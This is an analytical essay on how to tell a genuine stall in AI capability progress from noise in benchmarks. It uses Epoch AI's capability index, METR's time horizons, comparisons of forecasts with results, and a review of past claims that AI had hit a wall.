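If users needed only as much evidence as Massey and Wu's students did in the most stable and noisy setting, they would declare a stall after three or four disappointing releases and would usually be wrong. The comparison applies best to people who have to decide one way or the other, such as a journalist choosing a headline or a customer deciding whether to cancel a subscription. People who give a probability might be less likely to overreact, because participants in the first study underreacted in all but one setting.

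When progress is steady and the evidence is noisy, system neglect should also make people too quick to infer a speed-up from one astonishing demonstration.

When conditions are unstable and the evidence is good, people who neglect those facts are more likely to make the opposite error and be slow to accept that progress has stopped. For example, if several leading companies paused training at once, the chance of a real stall would be much higher than 2.5%, and a hard benchmark with many questions would give a fairly clear signal.

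AI differs from the experiment in other ways. Progress can slow gradually and can resume after a stall, whereas the computer switched bins suddenly and never switched back. People who follow AI also argue with each other and read expert opinion, which might correct their mistakes or spread them.

### Forecasts of AI progress compared with results

Even experts have expected too little progress on some benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. Its panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Panelists forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by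 the end of 2030.

After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, already reaching the forecast for 2030. The institute says this suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It also reports that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on other benchmarks, including MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

The law of small numbers applies to this result too. A reader commenting on the post noted that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score, but the result is a poor guide to how far off it was. The reader added that earlier models had each solved one problem, but together had solved three different ones, so the advance on what AI could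 already do was smaller than the rise from one to five.

The experts' forecasts resemble trend damping. They expected the best score to double in a year, from about 7% (one problem in 15) to 14%, and then take four years to reach 33%. But they may have had other reasons for caution, such as the difficulty of the remaining problems, and we can't tell from the forecasts alone which reasons mattered.

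Forecasters have also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. The starting values for the benchmarks include scores from OpenAI's o3 where available.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
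| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

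Of the seven forecasts, three were too low, two were nearly exact and two were too high, so not everyone damped every trend. But half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they might have been less inclined than most people to expect a slowdown.

The forecasters' reasons suggest that some mistakes had little to do with how people read a trend. Several thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. Some expected the SWE-bench Verified score to climb quickly because benchmark scores often do in the steep middle part of their curve. OpenAI later found faulty tests, which affected at least about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems and may have kept scores down. If correct answers could not pass those tests, the highest achievable score was about 84%, so a forecast of 88%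 was too high however good the models became.

The revenue forecasts are the survey's best test of exponential growth bias, and they offer little evidence of it. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning multiplied the starting figure, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times. These forecasters understood that revenue was growing exponentially but underestimated the rate. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

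Researchers could test damping more directly by showing people a real series of AI scores without the last two years and asking them to forecast the missing part. Half would see the numbers labelled as AI scores, and the rest would see them labelled as a company's sales. If both groups underestimated growth by the same amount, the cause would be a general habit. If the AI group's forecasts were lower, their beliefs about AI would be at least partly responsible.

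## How much data it takes to tell a stall from noise

Even someone without these habits could mistake steady progress for a stall, because a handful of scores may be too few to tell the two apart. The number needed depends on how fast scores usually rise, how often new ones arrive and how much random error each one contains.

### A steady climb with noisy scores

Suppose true capability rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a new leading model comes out every seven weeks. Suppose also that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 1.5 points of the true value. These assumptions are illustrative but close to recent conditions. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o3 an interval of 143.9 to 148.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5.

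As in the earlier comparison of release intervals, the expected gain from one release to the next is about 2.0 points (15 × 7/52).

Both scores contain errors, so the error in the gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, slightly more than the gain itself. The chance that a better model scores no higher than the last one is:

P(no gain) = Φ(−2.0 / 2.1) ≈ 17%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. About one release in six will seem no better than the one before, even if progress never slows.

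Looking at several releases together helps. If an observer fits a straight line through n evenly spaced scores, the slope of the line is an estimate of the yearly rate. The typical error in that estimate, called its standard error, is:

SE = σ / (d × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

Here, σ is the error in each score (1.5 points) and d is the time between releases in years (7/52, or 0.135).

- Four releases: 1.5 / (0.135 × √5) ≈ 5.0 points a year
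- Eight releases: 1.5 / (0.135 × √42) ≈ 1.7 points a year

The last two columns of the table assume that the observer considers two possible rates and picks the one closer to the measured slope.

| Releases | Time from first to last | Standard error, points a year | Chance of mistaking a rate of 15 for 0 | Chance of mistaking a rate of 15 for 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 weeks | 15.8 | 32% | 41% |
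| 4 | 21 weeks | 5.0 | 7% | 23% |
| 6 | 35 weeks | 2.7 | under 1% | 8% |
| 8 | 49 weeks | 1.7 | under 0.01% | 1.5% |

Comparing two releases to detect a stall is only slightly better than guessing. Four releases give fairly good evidence about whether progress has stopped completely, but eight can also reliably distinguish the normal rate of progress from half that rate, which four can't. Going from four releases to eight cuts the standard error of the estimated rate to about a third, because there are more scores and they cover more than twice as much time.

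Older scores are much less precise. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. With errors that large, the estimated rate of progress would have a standard error of more than 6 points a year, even with eight releases.

### Shared errors and record-setting models

The formula assumes that each score's error is independent of the others. But models take many of the same tests, so their scores share some errors. An error that raises every score by 3 points leaves the slope unchanged. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error after eight releases falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points a year. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) likewise notes that, on METR's own measure, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimates for each model.

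Errors that drift over time make the slope less certain. For example, if developers spend a year tuning their models to the same popular benchmarks, that year's scores will all be too high. Suppose the errors of neighbouring releases have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further release. The standard error after eight releases then rises to about 2.2.

Plotting only the models that set a record causes a different problem, because it shows slow progress even when there is none. Suppose eight equally capable models come out one after another, and each score has a random error of 1.5 points. On average, between two and three of them will set a record, counting the first, and the final record will be about 2.1 points above their true capability.

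The same selection can also create a false stall, because a model with a lucky score sets a record that slightly better models may fail to beat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for such effects by repeating its analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also used the best score available on each day, so that months with many releases would not count for more than months with few. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

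### The flat stretch of 2023 and 2024

The ECI record barely moved for more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The table lists the record holders in Epoch AI's data and how far each one lay above or below the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. The distances are calculated from Epoch AI's published scores and slopes.

| Record holder | Release date | ECI | Distance from the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
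| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | +2.2 |

In another edition of the index, with slightly revised scores, the record was 128.8 in May 2024 and 142.7 in December. In both editions, the record rose by 2 or 3 points a year for 14 months, then by about 23 points a year for the next seven months.

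Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 scored about 5 points above the trend line. The line was rising by 8.3 points a year at the time, so a model exactly on it would not have beaten GPT-4 until nearly eight months later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the line rose by about 10 points and the record by 2.5. About two-thirds of that shortfall is because GPT-4 started above the line, and the rest is because GPT-4o fell below it.

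Progress after any unusually large jump looks slowest when measured from the jump.

Nobody had the ECI in 2024, but an observer who had known these scores on 13 May could have used them to compare a stall with continued progress at 8.3 points a year. The observer would have expected a rise of 9.7 points since GPT-4 if progress had continued at that rate, and no rise if it had stalled. The strength of the evidence depends on the error the observer assumes.

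| Assumed error in each score | Likelihood ratio for a stall | Belief in a stall after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | about 150 | 97% |
| 3 points | 3.5 | 47% |
| As implied by Epoch AI's intervals (5.5 for GPT-4, 3.9 for GPT-4o) | 1.7 | 29% |

The 3-point row is probably the most useful, because record scores were typically about 3 points away from Epoch AI's line. That scatter includes both measurement error and real differences between models. Assuming 3 points of scatter, the observer should have considered a stall a serious possibility but not been confident of it.

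Eleven days later, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3. The same calculation then gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 against a stall, which lowers a 20% initial belief in a stall to about 10%. An observer who reported in early May that the record had hardly risen since GPT-4 would have been right, but could not have predicted from the scores that OpenAI would release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September.

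### How Epoch AI found a break in April 2024

Looking back from the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in the middle of this flat stretch. It started with 149 models released over four years and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − break date)

Epoch AI fitted a trend whose slope changes at one break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

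Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the models using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The two-line model, which has a break, scored better on both. One score implied an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1, and the other, which has a heavier penalty, implied 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI refitted both models to random samples drawn from the 17 points, the two-line model scored better 90% of the time on one score and about 80% on the other.

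The 8 April date is very uncertain. Even with 20 months of data after the break, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. Its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. An observer in May 2024, with only one month of data after the break, had no realistic chance of detecting it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more gradual. Estimates of the date based on METR's time horizons also differ. Epoch AI puts the change in trend in October 2024, shortly after o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March 2024, months before the first model with built-in reasoning, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend line.

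In a harder test in 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how well they predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. To avoid picking whichever result looked best, Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. None of the eight curves was designed to level off, so the test is stronger evidence for a past speed-up than against a later slowdown.

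### METR's trend and its error bars

METR's estimates are noisier than recent ECI scores. METR reports that its 95% intervals have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling, and that the intervals are wider for the newest models. If horizons double every four months and a new model comes out every seven weeks, the expected gain per release is 0.4 doublings, and about 29% of releases will show no measured gain over the previous one. The true growth rate would be three doublings a year, but an estimate based on four releases would have a standard error of 1.7 doublings a year. With eight releases, the standard error would fall to about 0.6.

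Models can be compared somewhat more precisely than this because they all attempt many of the same tasks. But the problem is still visible in METR's published results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was obviously more capable. A trend that is clear over several years can be hard to see over a few months.

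The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed METR's estimates of recent growth.

| Period | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
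| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match since 2019 is less impressive than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Estimates for individual models changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times as long as GPT-4's with the original tasks and about 60 times as long with the larger set, although neither model had changed.

*How to game the METR plot* explains why a few tasks can have so much influence. During 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. The larger set has more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

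The method of analysis can also change the results. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which made each curve slightly too flat and lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

After that correction, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Other reasonable choices give lower figures:

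- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduces the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Using other shapes for the success curve reduces recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25–40%, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

METR's standard curve can give a strong model a longer time horizon because it fails a few very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it hadn't actually done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

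These problems make it unwise to read much into a single model's horizon. METR itself sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. The problems affect the long-term trend less, because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000 and an error of 40% is small by comparison.

### An exponential or an S-curve

METR models its trend as an exponential, in which the horizon keeps doubling at a regular interval. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, which this fit places at 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

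Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for growth to level off. In their second model, capability is basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They argue that growth looked exponential because reasoning took off as basic ability was levelling off, so capability would soon plateau without another breakthrough. *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

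The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. If both curves start together, then at any time:

sigmoid = exponential × (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

| Share of the ceiling reached | How many times higher the exponential is |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% (inflection) | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

At the inflection point the curves differ by a factor of two, which is about the size of METR's error bars for one model. If the early doubling time is seven months, the gap takes another 11 months to reach a factor of four. A researcher with data only from before the inflection can't tell the curves apart, and one with a few points from just after it will find it hard.

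Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to 15 models, only three of which came out after the inflection they estimated. They also measured errors in minutes, while METR uses logarithms. In minutes, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by half adds about a thousand times as much squared error as missing GPT-4's by half, so the last few models largely determined their curve.

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the better fit could easily be a fit to noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that comparing the errors is not entirely fair. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

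*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves, including one that levels off, to METR's results up to December 2025. All four matched the past results almost equally well but gave widely different forecasts, so the data could not show which was right. A METR researcher replied that including models from before 2023 would separate the curves better, but the fits were still very close after the author added the older data.

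Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's horizons for o3 and Grok 4, released just before and after June 2025, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the single sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's newer tasks than on the old ones, so a fair ceiling on the newer tasks might be 310 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 719 minutes even after METR's March correction. Its horizon without the public tasks, 431 minutes, is also well above that ceiling.

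The exponential forecast was also too low. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of less than four hours for February 2026, or about six hours after the same 55% adjustment, but METR measured twelve hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge, because it was expected to match METR's projection until about July 2026 and fall below it only later. That projection would have been around six hours in July on the original tasks. Growth had exceeded both forecasts, since METR had by then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and recent models reportedly finish tasks that take people a week.

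These results are strong evidence against a plateau at the level and date implied by Ge and colleagues' simple curve. A sigmoid with a later inflection and a higher ceiling would also fit them, so they are not evidence that growth will stay exponential. They also do not refute Ge and colleagues' broader argument that continued growth may depend on new breakthroughs. Because their model would allow for a new breakthrough, only a claim about when growth will slow can be tested.

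### Choosing a scale

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks and technical paper but argue that the vertical axis of its chart makes little sense, because the time people need for a task depends on many things besides its difficulty for AI. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer when the passage is longer. They think one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another could give it 20 minutes. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for about five years.

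METR found that AI time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A Bayesian analysis of METR's data also found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The trend can be meaningful even if the horizon lengths are arbitrary. If a different set of tasks made every model's horizon 40 times shorter, the doubling time would be the same. Changing the tasks does affect the trend if it raises some models' horizons more than others', as it did when METR expanded its set. Marcus and Davis are right that the chart can't show when AI will be able to do a particular job, but their examples don't show that its upward trend is an illusion.

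People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about how much progress has sped up, because capability has no natural unit. On METR's larger set of tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released 29 months later, had one of 214 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had one of 719 minutes. Progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was about 12 times as fast as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in minutes gained per month, but only 1.4 times as fast when measured in doublings per month.

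Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so they level off as a benchmark saturates, whatever happens to capability. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* rightly criticises exponential curves drawn through scores on four benchmarks. One curve, fitted to only five scores, would have passed 100% within weeks. The article concludes that the scores show slowing, S-shaped improvement, but the limit on scores could produce that shape without any slowdown in capability.

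A claim of a slowdown therefore has to name its scale, though a complete stall would look flat on any of them.

### A measured update in August 2025

A disappointing stretch can justify a modest change of mind. In the week GPT-5 came out, many people claimed that AI had hit a wall. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a more careful response. Its author, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had thought at the start of the year that very fast progress was plausible, and that it might look like a time horizon of about eight hours by August.

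GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was somewhat faster than usual but much slower than in his fast scenario. He noted that a single jump with o3 could explain the faster doubling in 2025.

He then revised his probabilities that AI would be able to fully automate AI research:

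| By the start of | Probability in January 2025 | Probability in August 2025 | Implied likelihood ratio against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | about 15% | 1.9 |
| 2033 | 50% | 45% | 1.2 |

The evidence roughly halved the odds of the early date and barely changed those of the later one. Seven months without a large jump are strong evidence against a scenario that requires very fast progress soon, but little evidence about the next eight years. Greenblatt also considered that a steady trend should make people more confident that progress will continue, but he judged that this did not outweigh the disappointment.

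A reader objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap instead of as capable as possible, so one release was a poor reason to change a forecast. In a reply published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt said that most of the change in his forecast came from 2025 as a whole and that GPT-5 only prompted him to write about it.

His new forecast was still too low in the short term. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have put the best model at about 5 hours by February 2026, or 7.5 hours on METR's newer tasks, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The error was easy to find because he had written down the measure, the rate he expected and his probabilities.

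### Testing a claimed stall

Anyone who suspects a stall can do the same before the next scores arrive.

1. Choose a measure on which the best models still have plenty of room to improve, and decide which models count.
2. Write down the rise expected if progress continues, and the rise expected from a slowdown.
3. Estimate the noise from past scores, including the usual scatter of models around the trend.
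4. Use the noise to work out how many releases it takes to tell the possibilities apart, and set a date for the test. Start from an ordinary date, not from the last big jump.
5. On that date, estimate the slope and calculate the likelihood ratio.

Fixing the date matters because someone who checks after every release has many chances to mistake noise for a stall. In the example of steady progress at the start of this section, there is a more than 70% chance that at least one of the seven gains between eight releases is zero or negative. Someone who announces a stall at the first such result will usually announce one within a year.

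If r is the expected rate, b is the measured slope and SE is its standard error, the likelihood ratio for a stall against continued progress is:

likelihood ratio = exp(r × (r/2 − b) / SE²)

The ratio is 1 when the measured slope is half the expected rate. A lower slope is evidence of a stall, and a higher one is evidence of continued progress.

Suppose four releases, seven weeks apart, score 150.0, 151.1, 150.4 and 151.6. The fitted slope is about 3 points a year, with a standard error of 5.0. If the expected rate is 15 points a year, the likelihood ratio is exp(15 × (7.5 − 3) / 25), or about 15 to 1 in favour of a stall.

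That seems decisive only if the observer ignores the possibility of a slowdown to 7.5 points a year. The same scores are only about 1.2 times as likely under a stall as under that slowdown. The table's starting probabilities for the three possibilities are invented.

| Possibility | Belief before the four releases | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at 15 points a year | 70% | 16% |
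| Progress slows to 7.5 points a year | 20% | 52% |
| Progress stalls | 10% | 32% |

The observer now has good reason to think progress has slowed, but the probability of a stall is still below 50%. If the slope remains 3 points a year after eight releases, the standard error will have fallen to 1.7 and the probability of a stall will have risen to about 77%.

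## How earlier declarations of a stall turned out

Few people who have declared a stall in AI gave both a measure and a date for checking it. A simple way to score their claims is to compare each one, as worded (a stall, a slowdown or a limit of one method), with how much the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose over the next year.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* on 10 March 2022. He began with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

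Marcus mainly criticized scaling. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models got better at predicting text, at a regular rate, as developers increased their size, data and computing power. Marcus answered that these "scaling laws" were only observations and might stop holding, as he thought was already happening with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also argued that predicting words is different from understanding them. His evidence included research in which larger models became more fluent but not more trustworthy, and a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack in which programs with hand-written rules beat neural networks.

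Marcus's claim was about one method and was more cautious than the title, which suggests a stall. He wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that trustworthy AI would need to combine it with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

The score depends on which day is chosen. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to five days after the essay, and no model beat it until GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. The record had therefore stood for 51 weeks on the essay's first anniversary, but GPT-4 raised it by 7 points four days later.

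If the essay meant that deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong. Marcus was closer to right about trustworthiness, since chatbots still invent facts, though less often. People disagree about whether he was right about symbols. Modern AI systems often write and run programs to solve a problem, and in 2025 Marcus called this a vindication. But the models that write the programs are still neural networks, and developers improved them largely with more training.

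A less famous declaration came closer to being right. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau, although he added that many people at OpenAI disagreed and that he might be wrong. The record score barely changed for the next seven months, but then it rose quickly, and a year after the interview it was almost 11 points higher.

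### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that leading AI companies were having trouble with their next models. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) summarised the reports for TIME. The Information described doubts inside OpenAI after an unreleased model, Orion, fell short of expectations in testing. Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns from scaling at several companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a leading believer in scaling, said that gains from making models bigger had levelled off.

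The reports described weaker returns from one method, a narrower claim than saying AI progress had stalled. Marcus went further, telling Booth that AI had hit the wall he had been warning of since 2022 and that "now it seems like we are stuck".

Others disagreed. Anthropic said it had seen no departure from the scaling laws, and Altman wrote that "there is no wall". Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, attributed the disappointment partly to very high hopes, since people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. He also noted that OpenAI had used about 100 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, which came out nearly three years earlier. Another step of that size might need a million AI chips, more than any known computing cluster had, so there was no reason to expect it within two years of GPT-4.

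Nearly everyone quoted had a stake in whether progress was slowing. A slowdown would have hurt Anthropic and OpenAI with investors. Sutskever had just founded a company with less money and computing power than its rivals, and an end to the gains from scaling would have helped it compete.

Three Princeton computer scientists who had long doubted the industry's claims wrote a careful analysis at the time. In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in *AI hype*, a collection of their essays, that scaling would run out and that the only question was when. But in December, they and Ströbl argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but said the cause might have been a technical fault, a disappointing result, or a long effort to improve the model before its release. Developers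 had already used most of the easily available text, so further gains would need new ideas, and nobody outside the companies knew how many ideas they had tried.

Narayanan and colleagues expected fast short-term gains from inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer, as reasoning models such as o1 do. They predicted large gains in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and small gains in writing and translation. They also noted that reasoning models did badly as agents, though they thought developers could fix this fairly easily. On a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with o1-mini.

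OpenAI announced o3 two days after the essay appeared. Within months, o3 led METR's chart of long software tasks, so the problem with agents was indeed temporary. Gains were also uneven, as the complaints about GPT-5.2's writing illustrate. The essay's expectation that progress would become less predictable has been less accurate, since the ECI record kept rising at about the same yearly rate.

The news reports were largely right about enlarging pretraining. In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, the very large model that scored below o1. Marcus's stronger claim, that AI was stuck, was wrong. The record rose from 136.4 when he made the claim to 153.4 a year later, a gain of 17 points compared with the normal 15.

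There was already reason to doubt the reports when they appeared. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months earlier, so companies had a second way to improve their models, and it was already working on some benchmarks. Many journalists gave it little weight even in December. Lovely points out in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that the day after OpenAI announced o3, headlines in the *New York Times*, *WIRED*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested that progress was slowing.

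Lovely had made a similar mistake himself. In June 2024 he wrote that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4, and in January 2025 he said this had been wrong. But until late May 2024 the record ECI score was only 2 or 3 points above GPT-4's, so by that measure his description had been accurate until a few weeks before he published it. He also correctly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people.

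### The Stanford report of November 2026

After the backlash to GPT-5, predictions of a stall became more cautious. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, as seeing a "clear possibility" that AI would hit a wall, causing a financial crash. Later in the article, Bengio calls this unlikely and says continued progress is more probable. Someone who read only the headline would take the article as a warning that a stall was coming. Continued progress in 2026 doesn't count against Bengio's forecast, because he thought that outcome more likely.

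The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, published the third of its five-yearly reports on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel of 12 experts thought developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for frontier models cost too much. The panel expected the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

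The AI100 panel said that scaling, which is one method, is running into limits, but it did not say that AI had stalled. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the limits on scaling as the first of the report's 12 main findings. The last is that the past five years of AI development were unprecedented in pace, and the panel added that the next five should be just as surprising if the pace continues. In April, Stanford's AI Index, a separate report from the same university, had also described rapid gains. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*, scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, though OpenAI found faulty tests in the benchmark that make a score that high doubtful.

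Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI published its measurements of pretraining. These use log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The researcher does the same for every word or word fragment in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

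log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91). The model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

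Raschka concludes that pretraining never reached a plateau and had only become "boring" compared with work on reasoning. That is fair for 2026, but it overstates progress in the years before, when OpenAI's scores improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The new data weaken the panel's claim without refuting it. The claim was about how much models improve with more data and computing power, but OpenAI plotted its scores against time. If OpenAI spent far more on each new model, its scores could fall quickly even as each additional dollar brought less improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis.

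The improvement may also be a one-time catch-up. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of delayed research all at once. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting mainly long-term investment in research and computing power, and automation to a lesser extent. If they are right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed research.

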